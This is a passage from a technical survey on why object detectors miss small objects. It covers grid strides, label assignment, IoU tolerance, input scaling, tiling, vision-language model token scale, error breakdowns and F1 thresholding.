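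An obvious next step is to add a finer level, at stride 4. *SDD-YOLO* (2026), on spotting drones from the ground, notes that an 8-pixel target then covers 2×2 cells instead of one. The drawback is extra computation. For a 640×640 image, a stride-4 grid has 25,600 cells, compared with 8,400 in the other three grids together, so it would supply 75.3% of all predictions. *YOLO26-RD* (2026) uses this figure to argue against the extra level for road damage, where only 1.28% of the labelled objects are small by COCO's rule at the training resolution. *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection with P2 Enhancement and Quantum-Inspired Lightweight Structure Search* (2026) adds the level to a drone detector despite the extra computation and memory.

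*Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second drawback: the finest map responds strongly to background textures, which can obscure a tiny object. The method therefore merges information from a coarser map into the finest one before using it. On AI-TOD-v2, a later version of the aerial dataset AI-TOD, the best model raises AP for very tiny objects by 1.2 points, to only 20.8.

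Some objects are too small even for stride 4. An object 4 pixels wide shrinks to about one cell, and its 16 pixels contain almost no texture. A finer grid cannot add detail that the camera did not record. According to *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head*, the extra stride-4 level mainly helps with objects between 6 and 16 pixels wide.

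### Few training candidates, or none

The three standard grids produce 8,400 predictions for each image. During training, a step called label assignment determines which of these predictions are trained to detect which object. The rest are trained to predict background.

*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule in the YOLO family, that a cell is a candidate for an object only if its centre lies inside the object's box. A 96×96 object contains 144 + 36 + 9 = 189 centres on the three grids, while a 12×12 object contains about three on average. One branch of YOLO26 then keeps the ten best candidates for each object, so the large object gets ten well-placed cells and the small one gets only the few it has.

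An object at least 8 pixels wide and high always contains a centre from the finest grid, but a smaller one may fall between centres. A 6×6 object at a random position contains a stride-8 centre 56% of the time (6/8 × 6/8). With the two coarser grids included, 66% of 6×6 objects have at least one candidate, compared with about a third of 4×4 objects. Jocher and colleagues correctly write that a tiny box "may contain no valid anchor centers", but their introduction overstates the problem by saying that every object below the smallest stride lacks a candidate.

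If an object has no candidate, the detector learns nothing from it about its class or position. The cells around it are trained as background, which if anything teaches the detector to ignore it. YOLO26 prevents this by enlarging tiny boxes, but only during candidate selection. Random shifts and changes of scale during training also help, because an object that falls between cell centres in one pass may contain a centre in the next.

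Other detectors start from anchors, which are template boxes of fixed sizes placed at every cell. An anchor is matched to an object during training if their IoU is high enough. *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual thresholds for the first stage of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. Anchors with an IoU above 0.7 are positive, and those below 0.3 are background. The best anchor for an object also counts as positive if its IoU is above 0.3. If the smallest anchor is 32×32, its IoU with a 12×12 object is at most 144/1,024, or 0.14, so the object gets no positive anchor. On AI-TOD, Wang, Yang and colleagues found an average of less than one positive anchor per object. Lowering the thresholds would add matches of lower quality.

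A shortage of candidates can't explain the whole gap. Detectors in the DETR family match every true object to a prediction during training, whatever its size, but two of them, D-FINE and RF-DETR, still score far lower on small objects than on large ones.

### How far a box can slip

Suppose that a detector finds an object and draws a box of exactly the right size, *w* pixels wide and *h* high, but *d* pixels too far to one side. The two boxes overlap in an area of (*w* − *d*)*h*. Together they cover 2*wh* − (*w* − *d*)*h*, which is (*w* + *d*)*h*. The height cancels out:

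IoU = (*w* − *d*) / (*w* + *d*)

The box counts as correct at threshold *t* if this is at least *t*. Solving for *d* gives the largest shift allowed:

*d* = *w*(1 − *t*) / (1 + *t*)

Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *GroundAnything*, use this formula to explain why strict overlap is hard to achieve on small objects.

| Object width | Largest shift at IoU 0.5 | At IoU 0.75 | At IoU 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
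| 16 pixels | 5.3 pixels | 2.3 pixels | 0.4 pixels |
| 96 pixels | 32 pixels | 13.7 pixels | 2.5 pixels |

At each IoU threshold, the allowed shift is a fixed fraction of the object's width: 1/3 at 0.5, 1/7 at 0.75 and 1/39 at 0.95. If a detector's boxes were always off by 5% of the object's width, they would have the same IoU at every size, so IoU is not inherently biased against small objects.

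The trouble is that some errors don't shrink with the object. Edges blur over a pixel or two, annotators are not perfectly steady, and the detector has to work out a position much finer than the cell it starts from. (Some models based on language models also have to choose coordinates from a fixed list.)

Suppose a detector finds every object and makes no false detections, but places every box one pixel too far to the right. For objects 96 pixels wide, the IoU is 95/97, or 0.98, which passes all ten of COCO's thresholds, so AP is 1.0. For objects 16 pixels wide, the IoU is 15/17, or 0.88, which passes eight thresholds, so AP is 0.8. For objects 12 pixels wide, the IoU is 11/13, or 0.846, which falls just below the 0.85 threshold and passes seven, so AP is 0.7. AP is 20 to 30 points lower for the small objects, even though the detector found all of them.

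Diagonal shifts are worse, because the box loses overlap in both directions. *ApneaEye* (Shrivastava, Thacker and colleagues, 2026) uses thermal video of sleeping patients, in which the nostrils fill a box of about 9×6 pixels. Moving that box one pixel sideways gives an IoU of 0.80, and one pixel up or down gives 0.71. Moving it one pixel in both directions gives 0.59, and two pixels in both directions gives 0.35. Cheng and colleagues show that a diagonal shift of 6 pixels leaves an IoU of 0.72 for a 70-pixel object, 0.57 for a 40-pixel one and 0.32 for a 20-pixel one.

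Errors in a box's size have a similar effect. If a box has the right centre but extends one pixel too far on every side, its IoU is 0.96 for a 96×96 object and 0.73 for a 12×12 one.

### Misplaced or missed?

Yu and colleagues report F1 separately at IoU 0.50 and 0.95, which helps tell imprecise boxes from missed objects. They tested their own model as well as OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra and GroundingDINO, a detector that accepts class names as text. The test images came from COCO and VisDrone, a set of crowded aerial scenes with many tiny objects. In a separate test, the models only had to place a point inside each object's outline.

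| Model | COCO, IoU 0.50 | COCO, IoU 0.95 | COCO, points | VisDrone, IoU 0.50 | VisDrone, IoU 0.95 | VisDrone, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.8 | 26.1 | 82.2 | 65.2 | 2.7 | 65.6 |
| GroundAnything-VLM | 81.5 | 23.9 | 84.9 | 63.0 | 3.4 | 68.0 |
| GroundingDINO | 81.4 | 26.3 | 70.4 | 47.2 | 4.1 | 39.5 |

On COCO, the three models keep roughly 30% of their F1 when the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.95. On VisDrone, they keep between 4% and 9%. If box errors shrank in proportion to the objects, F1 should fall by about the same proportion on both datasets. The steeper drop on VisDrone matches what the formula predicts for errors with a minimum size in pixels. Size may not be the only reason, since the datasets also differ in crowding and camera angle.

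Imprecise boxes explain only part of the gap. The models also do much worse on VisDrone than on COCO at the lenient IoU threshold of 0.50, and replacing boxes with points hardly narrows the difference. GPT-6 Astra scores 14.6 points lower on VisDrone at that threshold, and 16.6 points lower when it marks each object with a point instead of a box. A point is an imperfect test of whether a model has found an object, because it can easily fall outside a tiny outline.

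At IoU 0.50 on VisDrone, GroundingDINO has a recall of 32% and a precision of 87%. For every 100 true objects, it finds about 32, misses 68 and draws only about 5 wrong boxes. Even if all 5 were misplaced boxes on real objects, they would account for only 7% of the misses. GPT-6 Astra's results are harder to interpret. It misses about 35 of every 100 objects and draws about 34 wrong boxes, so misplaced boxes could account for nearly all of its misses or very few.

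### Is strict overlap unfair to small objects?

Shrivastava and colleagues call the usual threshold of 0.5 "overly sensitive to minor localization errors" for nostrils, so they score nostrils at 0.25 and keep 0.5 for the chest. The lower threshold suits their system, which measures breathing from a 48×48-pixel patch around the nostrils. The patch is centred on the median box position over 31 seconds, so a one-pixel error in a single frame makes almost no difference.

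A threshold of 0.25 is very lenient, though. For a box 9 pixels wide, it allows a sideways shift of 5.4 pixels, which is enough to put the centre of the predicted box outside the true one. The scores for the two body parts are also hard to compare because their thresholds differ. The chosen detector has an mAP of 0.813 for nostrils and 0.909 for chests, and the difference would probably be larger if both had the same threshold.

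Other uses do need tight boxes. A driver-assistance system can estimate the distance to a pedestrian from the height of the box, because height in the image is inversely proportional to distance. If the box is 2 pixels too tall, the estimate is 2% too short for a pedestrian 96 pixels high and 11% too short for one 16 pixels high. The stricter treatment of small objects is therefore appropriate for estimating distance, but not for a rescue team that only needs to know where to send someone.

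### What the geometry leaves open

This arithmetic doesn't show how much each cause contributes, and neither does feeding the detector a larger image. When the input's width and height double, a 12-pixel-wide object becomes 24 pixels wide. It covers four times as many cells, has four times as many training candidates, and tolerates twice the shift in pixels. The gain in small-object AP that Robinson and colleagues measured with larger inputs is therefore consistent with all three explanations.

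Enlarging an image can help show whether a detector misses an object because the object covers too few cells or because the image recorded too little detail. Shrivastava and colleagues crop the face from each thermal frame and enlarge the crop to 640×640 before they search for the nostrils. The nostrils then cover many more cells, but the box around them still contains only about 54 original pixels, about 12 of which belong to the nostrils. Any improvement in detection from enlarging the image therefore cannot come from new detail.

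Yu and colleagues point out that their formula can be tested. If sideways shifts were the only problem, the failure rate for objects of a given width would equal the share of boxes shifted by more than the allowed distance. Researchers could measure those shifts directly, but would have to count missed objects and wrongly sized boxes separately.

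## Controlled experiments and error breakdowns: which causes matter

To separate the possible causes of missed small objects, researchers have changed one thing at a time: the training images, the rule that matches predictions to objects, the input size, or the number of tokens a model gets for an unchanged image. Changes to the training images and the matching rule have raised small-object AP by about a point, while changes to the size at which the network processes an object have raised overall scores by roughly four points or more.

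### More small objects in the training images

Kisantal and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. Small objects make up 41% of COCO's training labels but appear in only 52% of the images and cover 1.23% of the labelled area, compared with 88.59% for large objects. Small objects also matched fewer anchors (template boxes) in Mask R-CNN, a detector that extends Faster R-CNN, with an average of 1.00 each compared with 2.54 for large objects. The best anchor's IoU with a small object averaged only 0.29, compared with 0.66 for a large one.

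They tried two remedies. The first repeated the images that contain small objects. The second pasted an extra copy of every small object, slightly rotated and resized, into a random free spot in the same image.

| Training images with small objects | Small | Medium | Large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used once | 16.7 | 32.9 | 39.3 | 30.3 |
| Used twice | 17.3 | 32.8 | 38.7 | 30.4 |
| Used three times | 17.7 | 32.9 | 38.2 | 30.5 |
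| Used four times | 17.4 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 30.2 |
| Replaced by versions with pasted objects | 16.1 | 32.8 | 40.0 | 30.2 |
| Originals plus versions with pasted objects | 17.9 | 32.9 | 38.6 | 30.4 |

The last row has the best small-object AP, 1.2 points above the starting level, but large-object AP fell by 0.7 points. Repetition alone produces half of the gain (second row). Overall AP hardly changed in any version, so reporting only that number would have hidden the trade-off between small and large objects. The gap between small-object and large-object AP narrowed only from 22.6 to 20.7 points, which suggests that a shortage of examples is a minor cause.

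Neither remedy tests the shortage of anchors per object, because a repeated or pasted cup gets no more anchors than the original. The gain may also be smaller for current detectors, whose training already often includes pasting. Jocher and colleagues paste copies of objects into YOLO26's training images, but its largest model still scores 31 points lower on small objects than on large ones.

### Guaranteed training candidates

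To make sure every object has a training candidate, Jocher and colleagues had YOLO26 treat any box width or height under 8 pixels as 16 pixels when searching for candidates. YOLO26 still uses the true box to rank the candidates and to teach the network where the edges are.

A 16×16 box contains four cell centres on the stride-8 grid and one on the stride-16 grid, so an object under 8 pixels in both directions gets at least five candidates. The rule does not change 9×9 objects, which average only 1.7 candidates, so they now have fewer than 7×7 objects.

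Jocher and colleagues tested the rule on COCO with a modified YOLO11, an earlier detector in the family, and tried three sizes for the enlarged box.

| Tiny sides treated as | Overall AP | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True size (old rule) | 46.6 | 29.0 | 51.4 | 63.9 |
| 8 pixels | 46.6 | 27.7 | 51.6 | 63.8 |
| 16 pixels | 46.8 | 29.6 | 51.6 | 63.8 |
| 32 pixels | 46.5 | 28.3 | 51.3 | 63.7 |

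The chosen size of 16 pixels raised small-object AP by 0.6 points, while a size of 8 lowered it by 1.3. But 8 pixels is already enough to guarantee every object a candidate, so that size should have helped if missing candidates were a main cause of the gap on COCO. Jocher and colleagues suggest that 8 pixels is too weak an adjustment and 32 too strong. Chance differences between training runs could also explain the pattern, since the table gives one score per setting and the drops at 8 and 32 pixels are larger than the gain at 16.

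COCO is not a sensitive test of this rule because the rule affects only objects with a side under 8 pixels, while COCO's small bin extends to 32×32 pixels. The rule might help more on aerial datasets like AI-TOD, where many objects are that small. It does not help detectors in the DETR family, which do not have this shortage.

### Larger inputs

In *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026) trained YOLO detectors on VisDrone's aerial images at input sizes of 1,280 and 2,048 pixels. For the seven models that fitted into memory at both sizes, the larger input raised overall AP by 3.8 to 5.3 points. YOLOv10s, for example, went from 33.7 to 38.5.

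A typical VisDrone image is only about 1,360 pixels on its long side, so enlarging it to 2,048 pixels provides hardly any detail that the 1,280-pixel input lacks. Most of the gain must therefore come from spreading the same detail over more grid cells, which also gives each object more training candidates. For many of these objects, the original image had enough detail, but the detector's grid was too coarse to use it.

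Enlarging the input was also a better use of computing power than enlarging the network. YOLOv10s at 2,048 pixels beat the bigger YOLOv10m at 1,280 by 1.7 points with slightly less computation. The returns diminished, though, and a further increase to 2,560 pixels added only 1.0 point.

*SparseVoxelDet* (Sadoun, Sharif and Banad, 2026) reports a comparison in which the extra pixels do carry new detail. The comparison uses 1280×720 recordings of drones from an event camera, which reports changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. Shrunk to fit a 640×640 input without distortion, the recordings fill only 360 of the 640 rows, and grey padding fills the rest. Stretching them to fill all 640 rows distorts the drones but gives the detector 1.78 times as many rows of real data. When retrained on the stretched images, YOLO11n reached an AP of 84.7 at an IoU threshold of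 0.5, up from 77.3.

Enlarging the input image can lower the score for large objects. In many YOLO detectors, a part called distribution focal loss expresses the distance from a cell to each side of the box in steps of one stride, up to 15 steps. The coarsest grid has a stride of 32 pixels, so each distance is at most 15 × 32 = 480 pixels and a box can be at most 960 pixels wide. Jocher and colleagues trained YOLO26s with and without this part. With it, doubling the input from 640 to 1,280 pixels raised medium-object AP from 50.4 to 55.7 but lowered large-object AP from 62.8 to 61.8. Large-object AP rose slightly without it, from 63.8 to 64.0. The drop came from the limit on distance, which detectors that predict distances directly can avoid.

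Changing the network at a fixed input size can help too. In *FSDC-DETR*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a DETR-type detector extra modules meant to stop fine edges and textures from fading as the grids get coarser. On VisDrone, with every image at 800×800, AP rose from 14.2 to 21.0 for small objects, from 35.4 to 41.8 for medium objects, and from 52.7 to 58.1 for large objects. If faded detail were mainly a small-object problem, the gains should have been concentrated in small objects. The new model also has a quarter more parameters (40.3 million against 32.0 million), so part of the improvement may come from the bigger network.

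### Cutting the image into tiles

The usual remedy for large images is SAHI (slicing aided hyper inference), which cuts the image into overlapping tiles, runs the detector on each tile, and merges the boxes. Researchers have reported large gains from it, but Becker and colleagues point out that the baseline was usually the whole image at low resolution. Tiles show objects at a larger scale than that baseline, but a larger input would too, so the gains may come from scale rather than tiling itself.

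In a fair comparison on VisDrone, standard SAHI tiling scored lower than a single pass over the whole image at 1,280 pixels for all eight YOLO models. Adding tiles to that single pass, with a better rule for merging boxes, raised AP by 0.5 to 2.2 points. A 2,048-pixel input raised AP much more, even though it enlarged objects to only about 1.5 times their original size, while the tiles enlarged them to twice their original size.

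Merging explains part of this weak result. When a tile border cuts through a car, one tile can give a box around the visible part while the overlapping neighbouring tile gives a box around the whole car. Becker and colleagues show a case in which the two boxes have an IoU of 0.41, which is too low for the program to recognise them as duplicates, so it keeps both, and one is a false positive. Their method, SCAHI, combines the network's raw predictions from all tiles before producing any boxes, and gives little weight to predictions near a tile's edge. On the same tiles, it beat ordinary merging by 1.4 to 2.0 points. Another possible reason for the weak result is that the detector was trained on whole images, where objects are smaller than in the tiles.

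Tiles are worthwhile when the image is too big to enlarge. The aerial images in DOTA are several thousand pixels wide with up to ten thousand objects each, and training on whole images at 3,072 pixels exceeded the graphics card's memory. On DOTA, tiles with SCAHI beat the best single pass by 4.3 to 5.6 points of AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. This pattern held for four YOLO models and for FCOS, which has a different design, so it probably applies to most detectors that predict from grids. The point at which tiles become worthwhile will depend on the hardware.

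Tiling takes a lot of computation. On VisDrone, YOLOv10s with a single 2,560-pixel input matched the first version of SCAHI with 36% of the computation. A later version was 1.2 points better than the single input but needed 2.8 times as much computation. *ROI-Gated SAHI* (2026) criticises earlier methods for using much of this computation on empty background. It uses a small, fast program to propose regions that may contain objects, and slices only those. This is a risk for small objects in particular, because if the first program overlooks a distant person, the detector never gets an enlarged view of that part of the image.

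### Tokens and load in vision-language models

Some vision-language models, which answer written requests about images, let the user change the number of tokens without changing the picture. This allows a cleaner test than resizing. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, sent about 187,000 requests to 12 models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. The 3,398 images were architectural drawings, floor plans, photographs and artificial test images. Each request included an example of the target and asked for the centre of every instance. A point counted as correct if it lay within half a target's width of an instance, so box fit did not affect the score.

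Shi and colleagues explain the misses by two quantities, S and L. S is the number of tokens that a target spans on each side:

S = *m* × *s* / *t*

Here *m* is the target's size in the original image, *s* is the scale at which the model receives the image, and *t* is the width of a token in pixels. L is the load of a single request, meaning how much content the model has to search and how many positions it has to report. L has no equally simple formula, but the number of targets is a rough measure of it.

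One drawing in the study measures 11,236×7,698 pixels and contains symbols about 74 pixels wide, which are medium-sized by COCO's rule. But a model that accepts 2,500 tokens of 32×32 pixels receives the drawing at 17% of its original width and height, so each symbol shrinks to 13 pixels and S is 0.40. Because the number of tokens grows with the square of S, showing the whole drawing at S = 1.5 would take at least 35,000 tokens.

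To test the effect of S, Shi and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 at each of its three token budgets. Its recall for 8-pixel targets was 0.44 with the smallest budget, 0.54 with the middle one and 0.71 with the largest. The image was identical each time, so a lack of recorded detail cannot explain the lower scores.

To test the effect of L, they kept S constant and added content. Qwen3-VL found every target when there were two, but only 22% when there were 96. GPT-5.6's recall on tiles of architectural drawings fell from 0.77 to 0.47 when Shi and colleagues packed eight tiles into one image at the same scale, although half of these requests contained four targets or fewer. Length limits on the answers do not explain such failures, since 335 of 336 answers for the artificial test images ended normally.

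Newer models do better on both. Gemini 4 gets the same number of tokens per image as Gemini 3.8, but it needs an S of 0.29 to reach a recall and precision of 0.9, while Gemini 3.8 needs 0.76. GPT-6.1 showed no drop even with 324 targets in one artificial image.

#### When splitting the image helps

Splitting an image into several requests lowers L and can raise S. Shi and colleagues prove that splitting cannot lower expected recall if no part reaches the model at a smaller scale than in the whole image and neighbouring parts overlap by the width of one target. The proof also assumes that neither more tokens per target nor less content per request ever hurts. They tested these two assumptions in 40 comparisons on artificial images. The result was significant in the predicted direction in 24, and none contradicted the prediction.

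The condition on scale is easy to violate by accident. One common-sense recipe resizes every drawing until its symbols are 44 pixels wide, then cuts it into 1,024-pixel tiles. Symbols in a huge drawing end up larger than if the drawing were sent whole. But in a drawing of 2,489×1,301 pixels, the recipe reduced S from 2.86 to 1.40, and GPT-5.4's recall fell from 1.00 to 0.75. Where the symbols were already large, the recipe lowered recall in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, significantly in 12. It also changed the tile size and overlap, so scale may not account for all of the loss.

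Higher resolution does not always improve detection. When GPT-5.6 received full drawings in its high-resolution mode, each target got more tokens, but F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.33, so it is worth testing such a mode before switching to it.

Shi and colleagues recommend splitting the image so that S is at least 1.5 and no lower than it is in the whole image. They compared this rule with sending the whole image to five models.

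| Model | Recall on drawings, whole → split | Recall on floor plans, whole → split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.97 → 1.00 | 0.63 → 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 → 0.92 | 0.51 → 0.56 |
| Gemini 4 | 0.85 → 0.98 | 0.50 → 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 | 0.62 → 0.90 | 0.25 → 0.43 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.37 → 0.56 | 0.05 → 0.12 |

Five of the ten changes are significant: both for Gemini 3.8, both for Qwen3-VL, and the one on drawings for Gemini 4. Splitting used 3.1 to 8.6 times as many tokens.

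The findings about S should carry over to ordinary detectors, since S corresponds to an object's width in grid cells, and the VisDrone results with enlarged inputs are consistent with this. The findings about load should not, because a YOLO detector makes the same 8,400 predictions whether an image contains two objects or two hundred, so it has no list of answers that gets harder to complete. Load may still partly explain why GPT-6 Astra scored so much lower on the crowded scenes of VisDrone than on COCO.

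### Sorting errors by type

An experiment shows what happens when one cause changes, but most users have only a finished detector and its output. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) provides a program that sorts the errors in that output into six types, then corrects one type at a time and measures how much AP rises.

| Error type | What the program looks for | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | Correct the class |
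| Localisation | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of the right class | Move the box onto the object |
| Both | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of another class | Delete the box |
| Duplicate | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object that already has a match | Delete the box |
| Background | IoU below 0.1 with every object | Delete the box |
| Missed | An undetected object that no classification or localisation error accounts for | Leave the object out of the count |

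The street photograph with five cars had an AP of 0.683 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Its detections include one duplicate, the second box on car A, and one localisation error, the loose box on the distant car E. The localisation error is the bigger problem, since repairing it alone raises AP to 0.900, a gain of 0.217, while repairing only the duplicate raises AP to 0.760, a gain of 0.077.

An older analysis program for COCO keeps each repair in place while it makes the next one, so the order of repairs affects the result. If the duplicate is repaired second, AP rises from 0.900 to 1.000, so the repair seems to be worth 0.100 instead of 0.077. Bolya and colleagues found the same distortion with Mask R-CNN on COCO. The older program repairs background errors near the end, which makes them look far more important than they do when they are repaired earlier.

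TIDE works with any detector, but its cut-offs can mislead when objects are small. If a predicted box is the right size but 10 pixels too far to one side, it still counts as correct on a car 96 pixels wide. On a car 12 pixels wide, the IoU is only 0.09, so TIDE records a background error and a missed object. An engineer might conclude that the detector produces false detections and misses real cars, when it found the car but placed the box badly.

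A localisation error doesn't show why the box is wrong either. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of how detectors come to miss objects, reports that TIDE's localisation errors mostly arise in the part of the detector that assigns classes. For example, the network can produce both a good box and a poor one for the same object but score the good one as background, an error that better training for box positions would not fix.

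### Missed, or scored too low?

Detectors normally discard boxes that they score too low. Sadoun and colleagues kept these boxes, which let them trace each miss to the step that caused it. They ran SparseVoxelDet, their detector for event cameras, on 103,672 frames with 121,982 labelled drones. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, where F1 peaks, it missed 15,215 drones, with a recall of 0.875 and a precision of 0.854.

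| Cause of the miss | Drones | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A matching box scored below the threshold | 10,285 | 67.6% |
| The box scored high enough but had an IoU below 0.5 | 3,304 | 21.7% |
| The program removed the box as a duplicate | 1,319 | 8.7% |
| No box overlapped the drone at all | 302 | 2.0% |
| Another box outranked a good one | 5 | under 0.1% |

Sadoun and colleagues conclude that the main problem is scoring rather than detection. A suitable box did exist for two thirds of the missed drones, but lowering the threshold to recover them adds many false positives. At a threshold of 0.10, recall rises to 0.915 and precision falls to 0.651. By these figures, the detector would find about 4,800 more drones and produce about 42,000 more false positives, or nearly nine for every drone gained. Many of the low scores reflect real difficulty in telling a drone from background.

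The share of misplaced boxes depends on the lenient IoU threshold. AP falls from 0.87 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.38 at 0.75, so far more of the misses would count as position errors under a stricter threshold.

In all 302 cases without any overlapping box, the sensor had recorded no change in brightness inside the labelled area. An event camera records almost nothing of a drone that hovers against a plain sky, and no detector could have found these drones from that frame alone. In 136 of the cases, the sensor recorded a change there within two frames before or after, so a detector that also uses earlier frames might have found some of these drones.

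These percentages shouldn't be applied to other detectors. The system looks for a single class, so it cannot confuse one kind of object with another, and every frame contains at least one drone. Sadoun and colleagues also used the same frames to choose the final version of the detector, which tends to inflate the results. The drones it found have a median length of about 33 pixels, considerably more than the objects in AI-TOD. Other researchers can still repeat the tracing if they save the low-scoring boxes and those removed as duplicates.

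## The arithmetic of F1 and averages: how weak classes and small objects disappear

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 objects in two classes. The common class has 9,800 objects, and the detector finds 95% of them with a precision of 0.95. The rare class has 200 objects, all small. The detector finds only 10% of these, and half of the boxes it draws for the class are wrong.

Researchers combine classes into one F1 score in two ways. Pooled F1, or micro F1, adds up the counts of all classes and computes F1 from the totals. Class-averaged F1, or macro F1, is the mean of the classes' own F1 scores. In terms of counts, the formula is:

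F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

| | Objects | True positives | False positives | False negatives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common class | 9,800 | 9,310 | 490 | 490 | 0.95 |
| Rare class | 200 | 20 | 20 | 180 | 0.17 |
| Both, pooled | 10,000 | 9,330 | 510 | 670 | 0.94 |

Pooled F1 is 0.94, although the detector misses nine in ten rare objects. It would still be 0.94 if the detector never drew a box for the rare class, and would rise only to 0.95 if it found all 200 rare objects with no false positives.

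Class-averaged F1 is 0.56, low enough to prompt a closer look. But a single weak class lowers the average less as the number of classes grows. With nineteen classes at 0.95 and one at 0.17, class-averaged F1 is 0.91. The same dilution affects mAP, as in the earlier example of the radio labelled as a toaster.

Averaging over classes doesn't help reveal missed small objects when they share a class with large ones. If the 9,800 objects were nearby people and the 200 were distant people, there would be only one class, and both kinds of F1 would be 0.94.

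*ROD-Dataset* (Zandi, Azami and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about its own benchmark of 25 kinds of street obstacle, meant for systems that warn blind or distracted pedestrians. The paper says that people and cars make up 36.2% of the test objects, so a detector could have a high overall recall and still miss every fire hydrant. But 36.2% is their share of the whole dataset, and in the test images it is 23.9% (567 of 2,372 objects). The overall recall in the paper also averages the 25 classes equally, so people and cars together have a weight of only 8%.

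For YOLO12n, the detector with the highest recall, the class average is 0.889. Pooling all objects gives 0.881, almost the same. The two would react differently to a failure, though. If YOLO12n missed all 25 fire hydrants in the test images, pooled recall would fall by 1 point and class-averaged recall by 4. (In fact it finds every one.)

### One threshold for every size

Many researchers set the confidence threshold where F1 peaks, so F1 also affects which boxes users see. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) worked out which predictions to keep for the highest F1. They studied document labeling, but their argument also applies to detectors. The denominator of F1 is the number of predicted boxes plus the number of real objects. Each extra box adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is correct, 2 to the numerator. F1 therefore rises only if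 the box's chance of being correct is more than half the current F1.

When the pooled F1 is 0.94, a box is worth keeping only if it has at least a 47% chance of being correct, but a 9% chance is enough when the rare class is scored by its own F1 of 0.17.

The best cut-off depends on how well the detector handles everything else in the test. If a box around a distant cyclist has a 40% chance of being correct, it is worth keeping when F1 is 0.70, but not when F1 is 0.94. Better results on large objects can therefore raise the best cut-off, so that the detector finds fewer small objects.

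In the next made-up example, a detector gives small objects low scores even when its boxes are right. The test set has 900 large objects and 100 small ones.

| Threshold | Large objects found | Large false positives | Small objects found | Small false positives | Pooled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for all boxes | 810 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 for all boxes | 840 | 220 | 70 | 30 | 0.84 |
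| 0.5 for large boxes, 0.2 for small ones | 810 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 0.90 |

With one threshold for all boxes, F1 is higher at 0.5 than at 0.2, even though the detector finds only a fifth of the small objects at 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would find 50 more small objects and add 25 small false positives, but it would also add 180 false positives among the large boxes, which outweigh the gain. Separate thresholds for small and large boxes would keep the gain without adding the large false positives.

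Real detectors give small objects lower confidence scores. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture of Scale and Semantics*, ran GroundingDINO on COCO photographs of eight classes. Its mean score was 0.18 for small objects, 0.32 for medium ones and 0.52 for large ones. It found half of the large objects at a threshold of 0.476, but half of the small ones only when the threshold was lowered to 0.129. By their figures, a threshold of 0.30 finds more than 70% of large objects, about 30% of medium ones and well under 30% of small ones. Two other detectors that accept class names as text, OWL-ViT and YOLO-World, had similar gaps.

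Low scores for small boxes are justified if those boxes are wrong more often, so Soon and Hsieh compared the scores with the share of boxes that were correct. The scores were too low at every size, by an average of 38 points for small objects and 21 for large ones. They also measured expected calibration error, which normally gives more weight to score ranges with many boxes. It was about the same for small objects (0.102) and large ones (0.110), so the typical small box may be scored at least as accurately as the typical large one.

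Soon and Hsieh also tested separate thresholds, using the true labels to choose the best one for each size. F1 rose by 0.102 for large objects but by only 0.001 for small ones. The shared threshold in that test was therefore already almost ideal for the F1 of small objects but worked poorly for large ones. Soon and Hsieh conclude that no threshold can separate correct small boxes from wrong ones well enough. But recall can still be low where F1 peaks, so a user who cares mostly about misses might choose a lower threshold.

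They then tried using a formula to raise the scores of smaller boxes. Across 79 image-class pairs with both small and large objects, the share of small objects found by the ten highest-scoring boxes rose from 34.7% to 41.5%. But AP over small and large boxes together fell from 0.500 to 0.476 because small false positives also moved up the ranking, so anyone judging by AP alone would have rejected the change.

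Another approach is to set a penalty for each type of error. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (Sbeyti and Klein, 2026) proves that the expected penalty is lowest when the detector keeps each box whose odds of being correct are at least the penalty for a false positive divided by the penalty for a miss. If the penalty for a miss is four times as large, any box with at least a 20% chance of being correct is worth keeping. Unlike the cut-off for F1, this one doesn't depend on how well the detector does on other objects.

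The score that corresponds to a 20% chance can change with distance, because detectors give distant objects lower scores even when the boxes are correct. Sbeyti and Klein therefore use validation images to learn a threshold that varies with estimated distance. In their best result, the threshold recovered 95 correct boxes for every false one.

The best threshold for F1 also depends on the backgrounds in the test images. Backgrounds that cause more false positives lower F1 and tend to raise the threshold at which it peaks. In *From COCO to COCO-FP*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) added 3,772 photographs without any COCO objects to COCO's validation images. The AP of YOLOv9-E at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell from 72.8 to 65.7. They had selected photographs that caused false positives in another detector, so ordinary scenes without COCO objects would probably lower AP less.

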